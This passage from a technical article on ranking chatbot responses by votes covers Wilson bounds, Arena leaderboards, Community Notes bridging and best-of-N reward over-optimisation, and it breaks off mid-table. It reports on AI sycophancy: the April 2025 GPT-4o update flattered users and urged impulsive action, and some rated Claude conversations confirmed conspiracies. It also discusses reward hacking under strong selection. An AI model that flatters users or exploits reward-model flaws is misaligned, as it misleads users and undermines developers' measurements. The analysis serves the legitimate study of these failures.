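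This works because response 4 shares a feature with responses that voters did compare. Ranking individual responses by their own votes is the special case in which each response has a single, unique feature and so its own parameter. S then describes only which responses voters compared and how often, and the method becomes a more conservative version of the Bradley–Terry lower bound. It needs a connected set of comparisons and gives no useful information about a response without votes.

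Because the theorem leaves C unspecified and γ can be tiny, it does not give an allowance that can be used directly. It also assumes fixed, known features, so neural reward models need the approximations covered in a later section.

### How Arena reports uncertainty

The best-documented pairwise votes come from leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which rank AI models rather than individual responses. Each answer normally gets only one vote, because the models generate new answers for each user.

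Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the site's methods when it had about 240,000 votes on 50 models. They fit a Bradley–Terry model, giving less weight to votes on pairs that the site showed more often. They estimate uncertainty with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right. They widen the intervals so that all of them are correct at once with a chosen probability.

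A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. In a replay of about 214,000 votes, GPT-4 Turbo ranked first, while Mistral Medium could have been anywhere from third to eighth. This rule protects models from being ranked too low, the opposite of what a lower confidence bound does. A new model with few votes has a wide interval, and if that interval reaches the leader's, it ties for first place. Chiang and colleagues note that swapping the ends of the intervals would guard against ranking a model too high. Each model's rank would then be one plus the number of others that might be better. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues report in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that the site now displays ties when intervals overlap.

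These intervals measure uncertainty about a single average preference and can hide disagreement among users. In an example by Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The Bradley–Terry ranking puts model a first even though 40% of users like it least, and more votes would only narrow its interval.

### How a few votes can change the leader

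Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how many votes must be removed to change the top-ranked AI model. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two AI models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking model. Refitting confirmed every change of leader they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would have the same effect.

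| Platform (human votes) | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

*Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026) gives a slightly different figure, 83 of 2,575, for a platform with expert annotators, a description that fits MT-bench. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that expert voters and carefully designed questions made MT-bench more robust. However, MT-bench also compares only six models, and the researchers did not test these explanations separately.

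On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place. In a Bradley–Terry model, a vote changes the estimated strength of each competitor roughly in proportion to how unlikely its result was, so upsets like these have a large effect. For a model with a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves the estimate about 19 times as far as a win. A plain win rate counts a loss to a weak opponent the same as a loss to a strong one.

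The test removes the most damaging votes it can find, so it doesn't measure ordinary sampling error. But when removing two votes out of 57,000 can change the leader, the top two models are practically tied, and reporting overlapping intervals would be fairer than naming a winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues found cases even in interval-based rankings where a model held sole first place but lost it after they removed a small fraction of votes.

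### Publishing the best of many private variants

Companies can also select among models before any reach the public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Choosing the variant with the best score is best-of-N selection applied to models, and it is subject to the same winner's curse.

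In a test of this effect, two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Arena, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena uses the same scale as chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

In simulations, the best score rose with the number of variants, but Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Part of the gain is real, because the simulated variants differed in quality and testing helped to find a better one.

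The identical copies' scores, which were uncertain by about 21 points in either direction, give a rough idea of the part due to luck. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points too high on average. Ranking by the lower bound would not prevent this when the variants have similar numbers of votes. A z of 2.9 would correct for 27 variants, but Arena's readers could apply it only if they knew how many variants the company had tried. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing all scores, without letting companies withdraw any, and limiting each company to a few private variants at a time, such as three.

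They also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, which can weaken the chains of comparisons that connect old models to new ones. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

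In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it planned improvements but disputed some of the claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, LMArena also said it had helped Meta with testing before the Llama 4 release, as it had helped many other developers. This partly answers the charge of favouritism, but the winner's curse still affects the published scores.

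## Errors that more votes do not remove

The Wilson interval accounts for only one kind of error, chance variation in which readers vote. The formula assumes that each vote is an independent draw from the people whose approval matters. Ranking by it also assumes that their approval is what the developer wants. If any of these assumptions is false, more votes can narrow the interval without improving the ranking.

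### Votes that influence each other

People often vote after seeing the current score, or arrive together from the same link. Suppose every pair of votes on a response has a correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if everyone always votes the same way. The variance of the raw proportion is then

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the increase due to correlation. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

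n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If votes on a response have correlation ρ, their effective sample size stays below 1/ρ however many people vote. At a correlation of 0.05, any number of votes gives less information than 20 independent votes. A correlation this small is hard to notice. If 70% of readers like a response, knowing that one voter liked it raises the chance that another does only from 70% to 71.5%.

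The table shows the effect on the Wilson lower bound at z = 1.96 for a response with 88% approval.

| Votes | Bound if votes are independent | Effective votes at ρ = 0.01 | Bound | Effective votes at ρ = 0.05 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 50 | 0.76 | 17 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 91 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 99 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.67 |

Correlation between votes also reduces the advantage of having many of them. At ρ = 0.2, the 500 votes on response D in the blue sky example count as about five independent votes, and D's lower bound falls from 0.78 to 0.39. B's ten votes count as about four, and its bound falls from 0.60 to 0.39, so D is no longer ahead of B.

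A developer can estimate ρ by comparing batches of votes, such as those from different days. With 80% approval and 50 independent votes a day, the daily approval rate should have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. If it is actually 9 points, the variance is 2.5 times too high, which implies a ρ of about 0.03 within each day. This method misses any influence that affects every day equally.

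An organised campaign does more damage because it pushes the proportion in one direction. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on Community Notes that raters found helpful within about three hours. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later it lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another.

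### Who votes

Few chatbot users vote at all. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using an AI coding assistant. The developers left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. They expressed an opinion much more often in their next message, negatively in about 7% of turns and positively in 1%. Members of the public may vote at a different rate from developers at work.

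When users give no feedback, the reason is hard to know. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* treats silence as a sign of mediocrity, but in a chat it can also mean that the response succeeded. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often just end the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive feedback was rare and that negative feedback was common later in conversations.

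If people who dislike a response are four times as likely to vote as people who like it, a response that 70% of readers like will get about 37% approval. This does not change the order of the responses if the same ratio applies to all of them, but the order can change if some responses prompt a larger share of their satisfied readers to vote. In the following example, 100,000 people read each of two responses.

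| | Chatty response | Plain response |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who like it | 60% | 75% |
| Share of those readers who vote | 3% | 1% |
| Share of other readers who vote | 1% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up / votes | 1,800/2,200 | 750/1,000 |
| Wilson interval | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

The chatty response ranks first although fewer readers like it, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Dividing the thumbs-up by the number of readers makes the error worse, because the chatty response then scores 1.8% against 0.75%.

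The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of readers to vote. X does something similar on Community Notes, where it occasionally shows notes to users at random and labels the resulting ratings separately in its public data (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). Even then, some users who see a note may not rate it.

Reweighting existing votes takes less work than collecting new ones. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) applies raking to voluntary surveys. Raking adjusts the weight of each answer until the sample matches the whole user population on known characteristics. It can correct for having too many experienced users, for example, but not for unmeasured differences, such as how annoyed someone has to be before voting.

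### What voters reward

Even a perfectly representative vote only measures whether people like a response when they vote on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with the AI assistant Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. These included conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy or wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner.

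Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Where there were signs that harm had already happened, approval was below average if users had acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Approval was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not realise that the beliefs were false.

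These results show that high approval is weak evidence that a response is safe. They don't prove that people prefer harmful responses, because users voted on whole conversations and might have liked a more careful answer just as much.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

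OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score responses so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

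Testing also failed to catch the problem. Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It uses such tests to compare thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

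OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. But the A/B test would have been a poor safeguard whatever the cause, because it measured users' immediate approval, which was itself the unreliable signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) has a similar aim. It learns a reward from heart emojis, chosen partly because they correlate with long-term satisfaction.

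#### How the bound becomes confident in the wrong answer

Suppose 80% of readers approve of a flattering response, but only 60% would still approve once they knew how its advice had turned out. At 80% approval, the Wilson lower bound is 49% with ten votes, 71% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. With ten votes, the bound is below 60% because the allowance for chance is larger than the 20-point bias, but with 100 it is already 11 points above 60%.

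The definition of the Wilson interval shows when this happens. If votes overstate the true reward q by b, the bound exceeds q once

n > z² × q(1 − q) / b²

In this example, that takes 24 votes at z = 1.96. If the bias were only five points, it would take 369. Raising z delays the problem but does not prevent it, because at any fixed z the allowance for chance shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. The developer needs a different measurement, such as asking users again a week later.

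### Rankings that decide who gets votes

A ranking that decides which responses people see can also keep new ones from being seen, as happens with late comments on Reddit. Suppose a site always shows the response with the highest lower bound, and the current leader has 800 thumbs-up from 1,000 votes, for a bound of 0.77. A new response that 90% of readers would like would need about 43 votes at that approval rate to take the lead. If readers vote as rarely as the developers in Nam and colleagues' study, the site would have to show the new response about 7,000 times to collect that many votes.

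Waiting for votes can also fail when nothing is wrong with the ranking, because the votes may stop coming. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 Community Notes that met X's other main requirements but scored too low. About a third would have passed with enough additional ratings of the same quality. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from qualified raters after their first day, and 69% had received none after their first three days.

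A site can avoid this problem by using separate rules for collecting votes and for choosing the response it relies on. The rule for collecting votes should sometimes favour responses with uncertain scores, but the site can still use the lower bound to choose a response.

One way to collect votes is to show the response with the highest upper confidence bound. A response without votes has an upper bound of 1, so the site shows it immediately. But with a fixed z of 1.96, a single thumbs-down lowers its upper bound to 0.79, below the older response's 0.82, and the site stops showing it. One in ten responses with 90% approval would get a thumbs-down on their first vote. Standard upper-bound algorithms therefore increase z slowly as votes accumulate on the other responses, so that every response is eventually shown again.

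Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead. For each reader, the site:

1. Draws a random approval rate for each response from its posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the votes so far.
2. Shows the response with the highest draw.
3. Updates that response's distribution if the reader votes.

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the new response's draw beats the older one's about 20% of the time. This rises to about 67% if the new response's first four votes are all thumbs-up. If its first vote is a thumbs-down, the figure falls to about 4%, which still gives the response a chance to recover.

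A site could use Thompson sampling for 5% of its readers and show everyone else the response with the highest lower bound. If approval of the experimental responses is 20 points lower on average, overall approval falls by one point. A developer can also use the lower bound to choose responses for a training set, but then gets no further votes to correct a mistake.

### Checking the bound after every vote

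The Wilson bound's confidence level holds when the number of votes is chosen in advance. Suppose exactly half of all readers would like a response. A developer who checks the lower bound once, after 20 votes, has a 2.1% chance of finding it above 0.50. A developer who checks after each of the 20 votes has an 11% chance of finding it above 0.50 at least once. More than half of these errors come from responses whose first four votes are all thumbs-up, which gives a bound of 0.51.

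The chance keeps rising with further checks. With unlimited votes, it reaches 100% for any fixed z, because a long enough sequence of votes will contain a sufficiently lucky stretch.

If the site updates its ranking after each vote, the error is temporary because later votes bring the bound down, but it lasts if a high bound ends the voting or puts the response into a training set. Early checks can also permanently remove good responses. X's Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every 60 seconds and can delete a note after only three ratings if a model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. Miller and colleagues trained this model on incomplete sets of ratings, taken at up to ten points during a note's first 30 ratings, so that its predictions would suit early checks. This makes the predictions more realistic, but a note deleted because of unlucky early ratings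 still can't receive more ratings to offset them.

An anytime-valid bound is a lower bound that stays correct with the chosen probability however often the developer checks it. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler testing whether the true approval rate could be p₀. The gambler starts with one coin and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the rate were p₀. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one coin into 20, so if the gambler reaches 20 coins, p₀ is probably wrong.

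Suppose the gambler divides the first coin evenly among strategies for every possible approval rate. After X thumbs-up from n votes, the gambler has

1 / [(n + 1) × P(X)]

coins, where P(X) is the binomial probability of exactly X thumbs-up if the approval rate is p₀. The lower bound is the smallest p₀ for which this is below 20. It takes eight thumbs-up in a row for this bound to exceed 0.50, compared with four for Wilson's.

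The protection lowers the bound. In the blue sky example, A falls from 0.44 under Wilson's formula to 0.23, C from 0.80 to 0.746, and D from 0.78 to 0.755, so D moves just ahead of C. The bound also remains valid when earlier votes determine which response the site shows next, as in Thompson sampling. To cover N candidates at once, the developer can replace 20 with 20N. A simpler alternative is to fix the number of votes in advance and check the bound only once.

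### Looking for agreement across opposing groups

None of these methods removes a bias that many voters share. Community Notes tries to correct for political bias by favouring notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach, often called bridging. Bridging replaced a simple majority rule on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

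The main scoring model predicts the rating that rater u gives note n, from 0 for "Not Helpful" to 1 for "Helpful":

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. The last term is large when the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. The note's own score, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. The model estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without anyone labelling raters or notes as left or right.

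Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for all of them. All the +1 raters find the first note helpful, and all the −1 raters find it unhelpful. 80% of each group find the second note helpful. Both notes have 80 positive ratings out of 100 and a Wilson lower bound of 0.71. If we ignore the model's penalties on large estimates, the first note has i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, and the second has i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0.

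As of November 2026, the main model's basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Laprevotte. The second note passes and the first fails. X also applies other checks and recalculates the scores every hour. A note's status can change for two weeks after it is written. Since November 2025, a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

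The main model also requires a minimum amount of evidence. Its penalty on i_n works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has k ratings and they exceed what the other terms predict by r on average, then

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

To reach 0.40, r must be at least 0.76 with ten ratings but only 0.47 with 50. The formula has the same form as the Wilson bound for a unanimous record, n/(n + z²), and it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. In Li and Bakker's trial, the AI notes had fewer ratings than the human notes. 13% of the AI notes earned "Helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes, but only 1% ended up "Not Helpful", compared with 4%.

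#### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. People and AI systems both write notes but only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, X's own Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that earned "Helpful" status, while using 22% of all ratings. DiResta points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another format, Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it in response to people's ratings and suggestions.

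People still decide which notes appear, but their past ratings also train the Community Writer's models. If raters on both sides share a weakness, such as trusting a confident tone, the Community Writer could learn to exploit it, and the bridging model would count the resulting ratings as genuine agreement.

#### Faster publication and manipulation

Laprevotte proposes a rule that would publish notes sooner. A note qualifies if its evidence is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published, on each of eight measures of support, opposition and numbers of raters from each side. It must also pass some further checks. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X published. Among randomly selected raters who chose "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", 86% found the additions helpful, compared with 91% for all the notes X published.

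In the replay, about a third of the notes that the rule approved on early votes, before the two-week deadline, no longer qualified at the deadline. Rechecking them and removing those that failed would leave 22,351 additions, which 91% of the random raters found helpful.

Bridging makes one-sided campaigns less effective, but it doesn't prevent manipulation. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes and found, according to Laprevotte, that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters can suppress helpful notes. In Laprevotte's own tests, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted under X's current system. Adding the new rule reduced this to 6%, but it also let five accounts get 18% of their targeted notes published, up from 4%.

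Bridging would be harder to apply to chatbot responses, because most have only one reader. It needs several people to rate the same response, and enough earlier ratings from each person to estimate their viewpoint. It also corrects only for preferences that divide the raters. If people of all political views like being flattered, they will all rate a flattering response highly.

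## How best-of-N sampling over-optimises a reward model trained on votes

Best-of-N sampling picks the response that the reward model scores highest out of N, and that score is especially likely to be an overestimate. If the model's errors were only random noise, the true reward would still rise with N, though more slowly than the scores. In experiments, the true reward often rises and then falls, because some of the highest-scoring responses are unlike those the model was trained on. Using a lower confidence bound on the votes can reduce the effect of noise in the training data, but it can't correct the scores of unfamiliar responses.

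### From a few votes to a misleading score

Many reward models learn from pairs of responses that only one person has compared. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), developers usually treat that person's choice as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If 60% of people prefer response a to response b, a single vote favours b 40% of the time, the majority of three votes 35%, and the majority of nine votes 27%.

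Votes from websites have the same problem. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a model trained on pairs of Reddit comments, with the more upvoted comment labelled as better. A lead of three upvotes to two therefore counts as much as one of 300 to two. The developers scored StackExchange answers as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Rounding gives answers with two and three upvotes the same score, which removes some of the noise.

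*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very low to nearly 50%. Errors are more common when the prompt is complex or ambiguous.

A reward model can average out much of this noise by learning from many similar pairs. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels chose the better response in 84.3% of pairs on the benchmark RewardBench. Accuracy was still 75.7% when half of the training labels were replaced with random ones, and fell to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were.

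Averaging works less well for features that appear in few training pairs. Suppose voters choose a response with an invented quotation over one without it only 40% of the time, and the training data contain six such pairs with one vote each. The response with the invented quotation has a 4% chance of winning at least five of the six. If the data contain 100 equally rare and unpopular features, about four of them will look popular by luck. The reward model may then give a higher score to every new response with one of those features, and when N is large, at least one candidate is likely to have such a feature.

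The Wilson lower bound for five wins out of six is 0.44, so applying it to the feature's votes would correctly show that the evidence is weak. But a bound on each pair's votes would not show this, because each of the six votes is on a different pair. The strength of the evidence depends on how often people have voted on the feature, which the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues measures when the features are known.

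### Random and systematic error

Goodhart's law is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, two of which matter most for best-of-N sampling.

**Regressional Goodhart** is the effect of random error. In the simplest model, a response's score is its true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, so selecting the highest-scoring response produces the winner's curse. Gao and colleagues show that under this model, the expected true reward always rises with the score.

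**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches responses for which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better. Best-of-N may then select answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute some of these failures to learning a relationship from too few observations, so noisy votes on rare features can contribute to them.

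To compare the two effects, suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The random error in their scores also has a standard deviation of 1. One response in 200 has a flaw that gives it a very high score but a true reward of −1, so best-of-N always selects a flawed response if the sample contains one. The table shows the average true reward of the selected response.

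| N | Random error only | Random error and flaw | Flaw only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.98 | −0.97 |

Removing all the random error raises the true reward from 1.08 to 1.55 at N = 16, so better training votes can help. At N = 1,000, removing it makes almost no difference, because the chance that at least one candidate has the flaw is over 99%.

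El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how common very large errors are. The flaw in the example is rare, but it causes an error large enough to determine the result at high N.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to overcome, because Bayesian estimates can correct for it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate. A lower confidence bound on votes also corrects mainly for random error. New responses have no votes, so any correction for them has to use the reward model's own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a best-of-N rule that does this.

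### The first careful measurements

Measuring over-optimisation with people would require a very large number of votes. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the voters. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model scored them.
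2. The researchers labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels.
4. They selected responses by the proxy's score and measured the gold score of the winners.

The gold score rose with N and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Every label was correct by definition, so over-optimisation can occur without noisy votes. A Wilson bound would have had no voting noise to correct in this experiment.

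#### Measuring how hard best-of-N selects

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the model's ordinary responses. Let u be the share of ordinary responses that score below the selected one. The highest of N independent draws has density N × u^(N−1), compared with 1 for an ordinary response. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among selected responses:

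KL = log N + (N − 1) × E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the highest of N draws. The KL divergence grows slowly with N, from 0.64 at N = 4 to 3.6 at N = 100, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence and can be far too high. If a model gives only two responses, each half the time, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N candidates, which is often true of long answers.

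#### The shape of the curve

With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score from best-of-N sampling closely follows

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, and beyond that the selected response is worse on average than a random one. Because KL is the square of d, the gain reaches zero at four times the KL of the peak. For example, if the peak is at N = 19, where KL is about 2, the gain reaches zero at about N = 8,100. A developer who chooses an N somewhat above the best one therefore loses little.

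The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment up to N = 60,000. They attribute the eventual fall in gold score, described by β, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had smaller β, which suggests they are harder to exploit. A larger language model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

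#### The effect of more comparisons

More training comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size predicted the preferred response little better than chance, and selecting responses by their scores helped little. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

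Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the difference between how people vote and what they want.

### How much selection is too much

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the point at which the true reward starts to fall while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. They call it the hacking threshold. For best-of-N, it depends on r(u), the average true reward of responses at each percentile u of the proxy score. The expected true reward is

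f(N) = ∫ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As N grows, more of the weight in this average moves to the highest scores. If r(u) falls near u = 1, f(N) can peak and then decline. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the threshold:

∫ r(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward f(N) either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as N increases. These conditions are too broad to guarantee that result. Suppose readers like only responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and those above the 99.9th. Best-of-N then returns a response they like 61% of the time at N = 3, about 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000. This example meets the theorem's conditions, but f(N) turns twice. For best-of-N, f(N) is guaranteed to turn at most once if the true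 reward r(u) changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile u rises. A developer who sees the true reward fall as N increases will therefore usually, but not always, be right to choose a smaller N.

Khalaf and colleagues tested their approach on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with correct labels and others with 25% noise to imitate disagreement between people. Their main results are for noisy labels. In some runs, true reward rose and then collapsed. When the proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best choice was not to select at all.

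HedgeTune, a method for finding the threshold, needs true reward scores for a sample of responses. It can set N, or the selection strength λ in soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at a very high λ soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N.

In another test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt. When N was about 50 or more, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ had about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

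Without a gold model, a developer can find a good N by collecting votes on selected responses. For example, they could run the sampler on the same prompts with N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 and collect 400 independent votes on the selected responses at each setting. At 70% approval, each setting's approval rate would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. This test would detect a large fall in approval, but not a flaw that voters fail to notice.

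### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward M comparisons can support. They conclude that the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the largest KL divergence allowed. When K is small, stronger selection raises the possible gain. Once K exceeds log M by enough, only more comparisons can.

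#### The argument

In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses suitable. Someone compares M pairs chosen without knowing the rewards, and a selection rule then uses the results to choose a suitable response. Its expected gain over a choice that ignores reward is at most

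σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately:

1. **Limited selection.** A choice that ignores reward has no expected gain, and a rule that stays close to it in KL divergence can't have a large one. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The lowest value of this expression is σ√(2K).
2. **Limited data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data say nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them has no expected gain. The total gain therefore can't exceed the expected lead of the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

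Aouad and colleagues also prove that a gain of this order is achievable. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. If the labels are noisy, they rank the responses by win rate. Every response has the same number of comparisons, so ranking by the Wilson lower bound would give the same order.

If the proxy is the posterior mean of each response's true reward, the expected true reward of the selected response equals its expected score, so stronger selection by that score never reduces the expected true reward. The true reward falls in practice because neural reward models are not exact posterior means.

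#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a design similar to that of Gao and colleagues, but with larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 Arena prompts, and the researchers divided each set of 600 into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the total by adding prompts and keeping the number of comparisons per prompt the same.

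They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. They fitted several formulas of the form a + b × f(M) to these peaks, using ten training-set sizes. The table gives each formula's R² (1 is a perfect fit) for the smallest proxy with correct labels.

| f(M) | R² |
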